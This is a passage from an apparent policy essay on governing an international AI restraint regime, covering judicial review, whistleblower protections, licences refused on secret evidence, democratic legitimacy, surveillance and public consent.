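Courts should have the least say over the level of a limit, because judges are badly placed to decide whether a limit of 10^23 FLOP is safer than one of 10^24. They can decide whether officials followed the procedure and stayed within their powers. Challenges to inspections need the fastest review, since a site owner who has a month to contest an inspection could use that month to remove evidence.

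These safeguards weaken if the same people make the rules, investigate violations and judge them. The MIRI draft's Executive Council takes part in all three. It could keep making the rules, but let the Director-General's staff choose suspicious sites and a panel of judges establish the facts. The council would then decide on the response, as governments did after OPCW investigators identified the attackers in Syria. The two powers may refuse to let foreign judges rule against them. But they might accept a panel that only published its findings, which would at least make a false denial more embarrassing.

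Every decision should come with full reasons for the reviewers and a redacted version for everyone else. The redacted version could be short for an inspection and nearly complete for a change to a threshold. The redacted parts should become public after a fixed period, perhaps five years, unless a judge extends it. This keeps officials who made a mistake from deciding when the public learns of it.

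### Inspectors general and whistleblowers

An appeal corrects only the mistakes that somebody complains about. A developer that wrongly receives a licence won't complain, and the public can't see the file. Someone inside the system therefore has to check approvals as well as refusals.

In the United States, a secret court approves surveillance of suspected foreign agents, usually after hearing only from the government. Four of its judges in turn approved monitoring Carter Page, a former adviser to Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. In December 2019 the Justice Department's inspector general, an internal watchdog with access to secret files, found 17 significant errors and omissions in those applications. He then sampled other applications and found unsupported or inaccurate statements in all 25 whose supporting files he could check, though the government later judged very few of these errors serious.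 None of the judges had caught the errors in the Page applications, because nobody at the hearings had any reason to look for them. An inspector general for an AI authority could re-examine a random tenth of the authority's approvals each year.

Inspectors general themselves need protection from dismissal. In January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them without giving Congress the 30 days' notice and detailed reasons that the law requires. As with Bustani, the ruling in their favor came after they had lost their posts. A federal judge found that September that Trump had acted unlawfully, but did not reinstate them.

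Staff also need a way to report wrongdoing without leaking secrets. American intelligence employees can send a classified complaint to their inspector general, who has 14 days to assess it. If the inspector general finds it credible, the head of the intelligence services has seven days to pass it to Congress. On 12 August 2019 an intelligence officer complained about Trump's dealings with Ukraine's president. The inspector general found the complaint credible and urgent within the 14 days, but the acting head of the intelligence services withheld it on the Justice Department's advice. Congress received it on 25 September, about three weeks late, only after the inspector general had told a committee that it existed. The system was weak because complaints had to pass through a presidential appointee to reach Congress. An AI authority's inspector general should be able to send complaints straight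 to cleared legislators.

International staff are more exposed because most international organisations have immunity from national courts. An inspector dismissed for speaking up usually can't rely on her own country's employment law. In 2019 leaked documents showed that some OPCW staff disputed the organisation's findings about the chemical attack on Douma. An OPCW inquiry concluded that two former inspectors had breached confidentiality, and a further OPCW investigation in 2023 supported the original findings. Dissenters need somewhere other than the press to take a technical disagreement, even when they are wrong. An AI inspectorate could let inspectors attach a written dissent to a report, so that member governments read both.

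The MIRI draft's criminal penalties for leaks would need an exception for reports to the inspector general. If the body dismissed or demoted someone within, say, two years after they made such a report, it should have to prove to an outside tribunal that the report played no part in the decision.

### A licence refused on secret evidence

Suppose a company applies for a licence to train a large model. An intelligence service tells the licensing authority that it has intercepted a message about someone with access to the company's model weights who is working for a foreign government. The authority refuses the licence. In fact, the message was about a contractor who lost his access when the company dismissed him eight months earlier.

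Under a weak design, the company gets a letter that cites only national security. It can ask the same committee to reconsider, but it doesn't know what to rebut. If it goes to court, a judge reads the file with only the government's lawyers present and asks whether the authority had the power to refuse, which it did. The judge has never heard of the contractor and the company doesn't know that he matters, so the mistake can survive even though everyone involved is honest.

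The process may also be slow. If it took 14 months, like one of the ombudsperson's recent cases, and algorithms became ten times more efficient each year, the computation needed to match the planned model would fall to about a fifteenth. By then, the licence could be of little use to the company even if it won its case.

A strong design might run as follows.

| Day | What happens | Who sees the secret file |
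|---|---|---|
| 0 | The authority refuses and gives the gist of its reason: someone who can reach the weights may work for a foreign government | Authority and intelligence service |
| 5 | The company briefs a security-cleared advocate from a standing pool | No one new |
| 7 | The advocate reads the file | Advocate and judge |
| 10–25 | With the judge's permission, the advocate asks the company who has left its security team and when they lost access | No one new |
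| 35 | The advocate challenges the evidence at a closed hearing | A technical adviser and court staff |
| 45 | The judge rules, with a secret and a public version of the reasons, and sends the case back | No one new |
| 60 | A different committee of the authority decides again | The new committee |

Britain has used cleared advocates in immigration cases that involve national security since 1997, and later extended their use to other proceedings. Once the advocates have read the secret file, they generally can't discuss the case with the person they represent unless the court allows it. The company therefore has to brief its advocate first, and it relies on the gist to do so. In 2009 Britain's highest court held that people under strict anti-terrorism orders must learn enough about the allegations to give their advocates effective instructions. The government dropped some of the orders rather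 than disclose more.

American law already gives companies part of this. In 2012 President Obama ordered Ralls, a Chinese-owned company, to sell wind farms near a naval site in Oregon. Two years later the D.C. Circuit ruled that Ralls had been entitled to see the unclassified evidence and respond to it, but not to see the classified evidence. That rule would do little for a developer if the only evidence against it were classified, such as an intercepted message.

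Under the strong design, each contested refusal takes the authority 60 days of work. The project stays stopped throughout, so the delay does not add to the danger. The developer loses more from the delay, because the computation needed to match its planned model would fall by almost a third in 60 days if it fell tenfold each year.

The strong design also exposes the secret to more people. If it brings seven extra people into each of 40 cases, different people every time, and each person has a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance of at least one leak is about 24%. If they instead come from a standing pool of 20 people, each again with a 0.1% chance of leaking, the chance falls to about 2%, although one person's leak could then expose several cases. The gist might also warn a spy who still works at the company, so the judge could let the authority withhold it for a few weeks while investigators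 look for the spy.

The judge may also be wrong. Suppose that 10 of the 40 refusals are mistaken, and that the judge overturns seven of these but also two of the 30 sound ones. Suppose too that each safe project is worth 1, and that each of the two dangerous ones has a 1% chance of a disaster that does 1,000 times as much harm. If overturning a refusal granted the licence automatically, the seven safe projects would add 7 in value, but the two dangerous ones would add about 20 in expected harm. This is why the case goes back to a new committee. The committee could refuse again, but it would have to answer the judge's objections, and the company could appeal again if it did not.

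All this is much harder when the evidence belongs to a rival. If the United States objected to a Chinese training run because of something an American spy had learned, it would not show the file to a Chinese judge or an advocate cleared by Beijing. A reviewer acceptable to both governments, with standing arrangements like the ombudsperson's, might be able to read it. If Washington refused to show the file even to that reviewer, the objection could lapse after 30 days and inspectors would decide on the evidence both sides could see, so the United States would have to choose between protecting its source and stopping the run.

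## Whether such bodies can be legitimate in a liberal democracy

A body can give a company a fair hearing without having the right to regulate it. Political theorists call this right "legitimacy". *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) defines it as the right to make rules and penalize those who break them, and distinguishes it from the widespread belief that a body has that right. Propaganda or a lobbying campaign can change whether people accept a body without changing whether it has the right to rule.

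A legitimate body gives people a reason to comply even when they would have decided differently. It doesn't have to be perfectly just. Buchanan and Keohane argue that if it did, people who disagree about justice could never support the same institution. AI limits depend heavily on legitimacy because the numbers in them are partly guesses. Nobody can show that 10^24 FLOP is a better limit than 2 × 10^24, so the limit will last only if people accept a figure they might not have chosen.

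### Experts and voters

The political scientist Robert Dahl worried for decades about who makes decisions about dangerous technology. In a 1953 essay on atomic energy, quoted in Arms Control Wonk (2016), he wrote that secrecy had given a few people control over decisions of great importance to everyone else. His book *Controlling Nuclear Weapons* (Dahl, 1985) contrasts democracy with guardianship, the view that only a small minority is qualified to govern. Foreign Policy In Focus' *Nuclear Weapons Are Not Only a Threat to Our Survival but Democracy* points out that this view conflicts with the principle of equality.

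Guardians would need technical knowledge, an understanding of the public good and the virtue to pursue it. AI experts can claim only the first of these. An engineer may be the best judge of how likely a model is to escape control, but has no special authority on how much extinction risk people should accept to get cures for diseases sooner. Carlsmith and Bostrom disagree about how long to delay superintelligence partly because they weigh future generations differently, and computer science can't settle that disagreement.

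One way to try to make such bodies legitimate is for elected politicians to set a limit on acceptable risk and for experts to judge whether a project stays within it. Britain does roughly this with embryo research. The division is harder to maintain for AI because the available tests are weak, so experts must choose whether to risk approving a dangerous project or blocking a safe one, and that choice is itself a judgment about acceptable risk. Legislators can keep more of the decision by setting the burden of proof in law.

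An international body is further from voters than a national one. Dahl (1999), in *Can international organizations be democratic?*, concluded that an international organisation "is not and probably cannot be a democracy". He argued that citizens already struggle to control their own country's foreign policy and would have even less control over a body that many countries share. *A comment on Dahl's skepticism* (1999) adds that member countries often differ vastly in population and usually include some that are not democracies. The MIRI draft's two-member council gives one vote each to the United States, with about 4% of the world's people, and China, with about 17%, so the countries where the other 79% live have no vote.

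Moravcsik (2004), in *Is there a 'Democratic Deficit' in World Politics?*, replies that critics compare international organisations with an ideal that no country has ever met. Real democracies leave many decisions to courts, central banks and drug regulators when a subject needs expertise, when individuals need protection from catastrophic losses, or when a well-organised minority would otherwise defeat a large but inattentive majority. All of these reasons apply to frontier AI. A few companies would gain a great deal from looser limits, while billions of people who rarely think about the subject share the danger.

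Moravcsik thinks voters can control an international body well enough through the governments they elect. His main evidence is the European Union. When he wrote, its revenue could not exceed about 1.3% of its members' output, and it had about a fortieth as many staff as the comparable part of the US federal government. It could pass ordinary laws only with 70% to 100% of its members' weighted votes.

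But every government in the European Union faces competitive elections, while only one of the two governments on the MIRI council does. The Union also has an elected parliament. Moravcsik himself warns against generalising too quickly from Europe.

His standard, the usual practice of existing democracies, is also a poor guide to how they should handle their most dangerous technology. An American president can order a nuclear attack without anyone else's consent. Van Buuren's *The Arsenal and the Ballot Box* (2025) describes nuclear-armed democracies as "restricted" democracies. The Loop's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons* recounts how secrecy made it easier for France to expose thousands of civilians to radiation during its nuclear tests in Polynesia. An AI body could be as democratic as these nuclear arrangements and still deserve little trust. A drug regulator that publishes its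 reasons and answers to a legislature is a better model.

### Testing the MIRI draft

Buchanan and Keohane look for a standard stricter than the consent of governments but less demanding than world democracy. Many governments don't represent their people, and weak countries often can't realistically refuse what strong ones propose. Requiring every government's consent would also give tyrannies a veto. World democracy would need a free press and a shared public debate, neither of which exists worldwide.

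They therefore look for the continuing consent of democracies that respect their citizens' rights, along with the other conditions in the table. All of these conditions are strong presumptions rather than absolute requirements. The more fully a body meets them, the better its claim to rule.

| Condition | How the MIRI draft measures up |
|---|---|
| Continuing consent of rights-respecting democracies | Partly. Democracies may choose whether to join, but only the United States would have a vote, and members could attack projects in countries that never joined |
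| Minimal moral acceptability: the body does not persist in violating basic human rights | Uncertain. A limit on chips violates no basic right, but a mistaken strike could kill civilians |
| Comparative benefit: no feasible alternative would do significantly better | Yes, if the danger is large and milder measures would not contain it |
| Institutional integrity: the body's conduct matches its own rules and goals | Doubtful, because either founding member can block a finding against itself |
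| Continuing review with outside critics | Weak, because the technical staff must share everything they collect only with the two governments |

The MIRI draft's worst problem is integrity. Buchanan and Keohane presume a body illegitimate if its procedures predictably undermine its own goals. Their example is a Security Council that can't stop mass atrocities because of how it makes decisions. The draft is meant to prevent anyone from building superintelligence, but its procedures can't establish a violation by either of the two countries most able to build it. Barring an accused country from voting on its own case would remove much of this objection.

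The draft does better on comparative benefit, but only if its premise about the danger is right. If an unrestrained race had a 10% chance of killing everyone, it would be hard to find a less restrictive arrangement that did as much good. If the chance were negligible, the body would impose large burdens for almost no benefit. Buchanan and Keohane accept that a flawed body may be legitimate if the alternatives are grim and the body is able and willing to improve. People who run a restraint regime would therefore have a reason to exaggerate the danger, so someone outside the regime has to estimate it too.

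That is partly why Buchanan and Keohane give so much weight to outside critics. Outsiders can tell whether a body answers questions, even though they usually can't tell whether it is keeping its own rules. Buchanan and Keohane compare a secretive institution to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car. They want a strong presumption of openness that a good reason can overcome. A restraint regime would have a good reason to hide a developer's training methods, but a much weaker one to hide how members voted, which projects received exemptions or why it changed a threshold.

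### Freedom to do research

Independent scientists and campaign groups usually check such bodies from outside. Buchanan and Keohane suggest that officials behave better when they can't predict which outsiders will piece together damaging information. The MIRI draft's research restrictions would weaken accountability as well as liberty, because they would leave fewer people able to do this checking. Anyone who wants to show that a threshold is too strict or too loose has to understand current training methods, and the draft would make it illegal to teach or publish some of that knowledge.

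Liberal states find it easier to justify banning a dangerous experiment than banning a publication, because an experiment can harm bystanders directly, while a paper does harm only if a reader misuses it. In March 1979 an American judge stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article, written from unclassified sources, on how hydrogen bombs work. The government dropped the case that September after a newspaper published similar information, and the article came out soon afterwards.

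In December 2011, a panel advising the US government asked two journals to leave the methods out of papers on making bird flu spread between mammals. The panel reversed itself the following March after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full. Reasonable experts disagreed about the danger even after reading the work. A body overseeing AI would face many more such decisions, often about methods whose effects nobody could yet measure.

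Scher and colleagues defend the restrictions as a way to avoid a worse future, in which governments want to monitor ordinary computers. The restrictions would bind relatively few specialists to protect the privacy of billions of people. That is a reasonable exchange if the restrictions work, but if they fail, society could lose both the specialists' freedom and everyone's privacy.

The body could reduce this harm by always allowing people to publish criticism of the limits, evidence about risks and explanations of methods that are already public. It could also require officials to justify each restricted topic every year. Some dangerous information would probably still be published. But a regime that could prosecute its best-informed critics would be hard to reconcile with Buchanan and Keohane's standard.

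### Surveillance and the vulnerable world

Nick Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) is the best-known argument that survival might require mass surveillance. Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but a black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. For example, if anyone could make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery, some people among billions would do it, and today's police could not stop them all.

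Bostrom argues that if a sufficiently dangerous technology is possible and people keep inventing, civilisation will probably be devastated unless the world changes how it is governed. If individuals could cause the disaster, governments would need to prevent nearly every attempt, and if states could cause it, they would need a reliable way to restrain one another. In his most extreme illustration, everyone wears a device with cameras and microphones, and AI alerts officials to suspicious behaviour. He says survival might require such a system but does not recommend building it now.

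Nobody knows whether people could invent a technology that would destroy civilization unless it was tightly controlled, and a world government with enough surveillance to control it might itself be a permanent disaster. The economist Bryan Caplan guessed in 2008 that there was a 5% chance of a totalitarian world government arising within a thousand years and lasting at least a thousand more. He raised his guess to 25% if the number of countries fell to one. Both numbers are little more than intuition.

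Others would rather build defences. Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My techno-optimism* (2023) for speeding up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge, such as better cybersecurity and protection against pandemics. Scher and colleagues reply that some technologies, possibly including biological weapons, may favour attackers. Even where defenders would eventually gain the advantage, an attack may come first. For example, AI could learn to break into vital computer systems before anyone has used it to secure them.

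Enforcing limits on frontier AI doesn't yet require surveillance of everyone, because training takes thousands of chips and inspectors can watch data centres rather than homes. That could change quickly. One H100 chip performs about 2.6 × 10^21 FLOP in a month. If the computation needed for a given capability fell threefold a year, then after about 5.4 years a single chip could achieve in a month what takes 10^24 FLOP today. If it fell tenfold a year, that would take about 2.6 years. A regime that had promised to watch only data centres would then have to break its promise or accept that it could no longer enforce the limit.

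Governments have stretched surveillance powers before. After the attacks of September 2001, the US National Security Agency secretly collected records of most Americans' phone calls, later relying on a law that allowed it to obtain records relevant to an investigation. The public learned of this in 2013 from a leak. A federal oversight board found no case in which the programme made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation, and Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015. An AI law could reduce this danger by listing what inspectors may monitor and requiring a new vote to expand the list.

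### Which path concentrates power more

Carlsmith supports restraint but fears that it could concentrate power. Because rival countries lack a neutral regulator, the same group may end up with the power both to approve AI and to use it. That could happen through a single joint project, or through one country using AI-powered military superiority to enforce limits on everyone else. The second possibility especially worries him, even if that country is a democracy.

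Scher and colleagues reply that the current race is more dangerous. A private company would probably build the first superintelligence, perhaps with government help and with little public oversight. If the company could control it, "perhaps 1-10 individuals" might hold that power. An agreement would give the public time to set up checks. Carlsmith accepts that the race poses this danger and that a delay could help. He adds that governments unconvinced by talk of extinction might still join an agreement to prevent a rival from gaining permanent military supremacy.

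What an institution would control matters more to this argument than how many people would run it, since a council of two governments could also leave decisions to two leaders. The MIRI council could stop others from building superintelligence but would not have one itself. A joint laboratory could have one, so Carlsmith's worry is most serious for that design.

The danger from the race also depends on whether anyone can control superintelligence. Suppose that owners who could control it would have a 50% chance of gaining permanent, unchecked power. Someone who thinks control is 20% likely should then put the chance of that outcome at 10%, while someone who thinks control is 80% likely should put it at 40%. So MIRI's reply should appeal most to people who are more optimistic than MIRI about controlling AI.

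Restraint has to reduce the later danger by enough to make up for any danger it creates. Let q be the chance that an unrestrained race ends in permanent unchecked power, and q′ the chance of that outcome once the limits end. Let a be the yearly chance that the restraint regime itself becomes such a power. After T years of limits, restraint has made the outcome less likely if:

(1 − a)^T × (1 − q′) > 1 − q

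Suppose q is 20% and the limits last ten years. If a is 1%, the limits are worthwhile only if the later danger falls below about 11.5% by the end of the decade. If a is 0.2%, it only has to fall below about 18.4%. A well-designed body could therefore be worthwhile even if countries made only modest use of the time, but a badly designed one would be worthwhile only if they used the time very well.

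Nobody can measure these chances, but some features of a proposal suggest whether they are favorable. The body is less dangerous if it owns no frontier models, commands no armed forces, is subject to sunset clauses, and leaves its members able to resist it together. Restraint is more likely to be worthwhile if countries use the time to prepare courts, legislatures and armies for powerful AI.

Even a well-designed body could shift power between its members. Carlsmith warns that limits could cause democracies to lose their lead over authoritarian states and, in the worst case, allow those states to dominate permanently. He thinks people concerned with AI safety have been too reluctant to admit this trade-off. The risk is smaller if the limits hold every country at its current level and larger if rivals catch up, so a government would want to know which is happening each time it considers renewing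 the limits.

### Companies that put everyone at risk

The developers' claim to decide can be challenged in the same way. Scher and colleagues quote Dario Amodei's estimate of a 10–25% chance that something goes catastrophically wrong "on the scale of human civilization". Sam Altman has called superintelligence probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. A company's customers and investors agree to deal with it, but most of the people it may endanger have not.

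A defender of the companies could answer that everyone imposes risks on others without asking, as drivers do on pedestrians. The legal scholar George Fletcher argued in 1972 that such risks are fair when people impose roughly equal ones on each other, and that someone who imposes a much larger risk owes compensation for the harm it causes. Most people impose no comparable risk on an AI company, and compensation would be impossible if the company killed everyone.

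The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's safety goals imply that an average person living near a nuclear plant should have no more than about a 1 in 2 million chance each year of being promptly killed by a reactor accident. A one-time 1% risk of everyone being killed would expose each person to as much risk as living near a plant at that limit for about 20,000 years.

Elected governments could stop the companies and mostly have not, which might count as the kind of indirect consent that Moravcsik defends. This is a better argument than the comparison with drivers, but legislators who don't know what a company is building have hardly authorised it. Even an informed vote in Washington would not represent people in Nairobi or Jakarta.

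The same objection applies to a council of two governments. Many people never consented to a restraint regime, but even fewer consented to the race, so lack of consent alone doesn't settle the argument against restraint. Critics would also have to show that the race is safer, or that some other arrangement would leave fewer people without a say.

### Whose consent counts

Today's voters can consent through a legislature or a referendum, but a treaty that lasts decades will bind people who were children when it began. Regular votes on renewal let them reconsider the treaty, though people not yet born still cannot vote. Carlsmith calls leaving them out of decisions about humanity's future "a morally glaring omission".

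Some countries have appointed officials to speak for future people, but these posts are easy to remove or weaken because the people they represent can't vote. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and let the post lapse five years later. Hungary created an ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and reduced the post to a deputy's in 2012.

Courts can provide some protection. In 2021 Germany's Constitutional Court found part of the country's climate law unconstitutional because it left too much of the burden of cutting emissions until after 2030. The court's reasoning suggests that with AI, too, people alive now should avoid choices that leave later generations with few choices of their own. Extinction would violate this principle completely. A permanent dictatorship set up to enforce a temporary limit would also violate it, though the limit itself would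 not.

Countries with no frontier developers could speak for themselves, but they have had little chance to. A UN advisory body found in 2024 that 118 countries had taken part in none of seven major international efforts on AI governance. *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that an interviewer at a UN summit in July 2026 asked how poorer countries could get more than "a performative seat at the table". Annalena Baerbock, then president of the General Assembly, replied that agreement among 193 countries was almost impossible. A new UN commission on AI included heads of state and executives from Nvidia, Amazon and Microsoft but nobody from civil society, and the American and Chinese governments did not take part.

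Excluded countries would also suffer in any catastrophe, and they might lose the most from delay. About 4.8 million children under five died in 2023, most of them in sub-Saharan Africa and southern Asia. If advanced AI would bring better medicine, postponing it would seriously harm those regions. The MIRI draft would allow specialised AI for drug discovery to continue, which would reduce this harm but not eliminate it.

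Giving each excluded country a veto would probably prevent any limit, but giving these countries no say risks a revolt like the one over nuclear weapons. Many countries without such weapons thought the nuclear powers had broken their promise to work towards disarmament. In July 2017, 122 countries voted for a treaty banning nuclear weapons altogether, and no nuclear power has joined it. An AI council could at least elect some members from countries without frontier developers and publish a reply whenever most of those countries opposed a decision. Those countries would then have grounds to demand a hearing before the two leading powers changed a limit, and evidence to use if those powers ignored them.

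### What counts as public support

In October 2025 a public statement called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there was "strong public buy-in" and broad scientific consensus that developers could build it safely and controllably. Tens of thousands of people signed it, including Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. Miotti, who runs the campaign group ControlAI, writes in the online magazine Persuasion that over 150 British and Canadian lawmakers have also called for binding limits on superintelligence, up to a ban.

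The statement did not define strong buy-in. It also made public support a condition for lifting the ban, but not for imposing it. That makes sense if developers need permission to put people at risk. It is less satisfactory if the ban also brings inspections, restricts research and delays new treatments, because those would affect the public too.

Polls have consistently found support for caution.

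| Poll | Sample | What it asked about | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rethink Priorities, April 2023 | 2,444 US adults | A pause on some AI research | 51% in favour, 25% against |
| YouGov for ControlAI, January 2025 | 2,344 British adults | A ban on developing AI smarter than humans | 60% in favour |
| Gallup, April–May 2025 | 3,128 US adults | Keeping rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly, or developing AI as fast as possible with fewer rules | 80% for keeping rules, 9% for speed |
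| Future of Life Institute, September–October 2025 | 2,000 US adults | Whether and when to develop superhuman AI | 64% said not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never |

Two of the sponsors had a stake in the result. ControlAI campaigns for a ban, and the Future of Life Institute organised the superintelligence statement. Gallup's partner was founded to strengthen the United States in its technological competition with China, so Gallup's result is harder to dismiss as advocacy.

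Wording also matters. YouGov found 58% to 61% support for a pause shortly before Rethink Priorities found 51%, a gap several times the usual sampling error for a poll of this size. Rethink Priorities thought its more neutral wording might explain the difference. None of the questions in the table mentioned a Chinese vote on American projects, a ban on publishing some research or strikes on foreign data centres. The polls show that many people want AI companies to be more careful, but not that they would accept everything a restraint regime might do.

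A citizens' assembly can put these trade-offs to people directly. Organisers choose members by lottery and give them time to question experts before they make recommendations. Dahl proposed something similar in 1989, a "minipopulus" of perhaps a thousand randomly chosen citizens who would study one issue for about a year.

An assembly of 99 Irish citizens considered the country's near-total ban on abortion. In 2017, 64% of those voting recommended allowing abortion without restriction as to reason, at least in early pregnancy. In the referendum that followed, 66% of voters chose to remove the constitutional ban. The two questions were not identical, but the assembly's view was close to the wider public's on a subject that politicians had avoided for years.

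France's assembly on climate change ended less well. President Macron promised to pass on its 150 members' proposals "without filter", then rejected or weakened many of them. In early 2021 the members gave the government's response an average score of 3.3 out of 10. An assembly can leave people more cynical if politicians promise not to ignore it but remain free to do so.

Citizens' assemblies have dealt less with limits on AI. In 2024 Belgium asked 60 randomly chosen residents for advice on the European Union's AI policy, a much broader question than whether to halt frontier development. An assembly considering such limits would struggle to find neutral experts, since many of the best-informed people work for AI companies or campaign against them. Its members also could not see most of the secret evidence.

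Members of a citizens' assembly would not need secret evidence to say how much risk they would accept for faster medical progress, or which kinds of surveillance they would refuse at any level of risk. Governments could put these questions to separate assemblies in several countries, including some without frontier developers, before negotiators settled the treaty and again before each major review. Agreement among the assemblies would give negotiators better evidence of public support than a poll can. If the assemblies disagreed, the legislatures that had to ratify the treaty would at least know which powers their own citizens were unwilling to grant.
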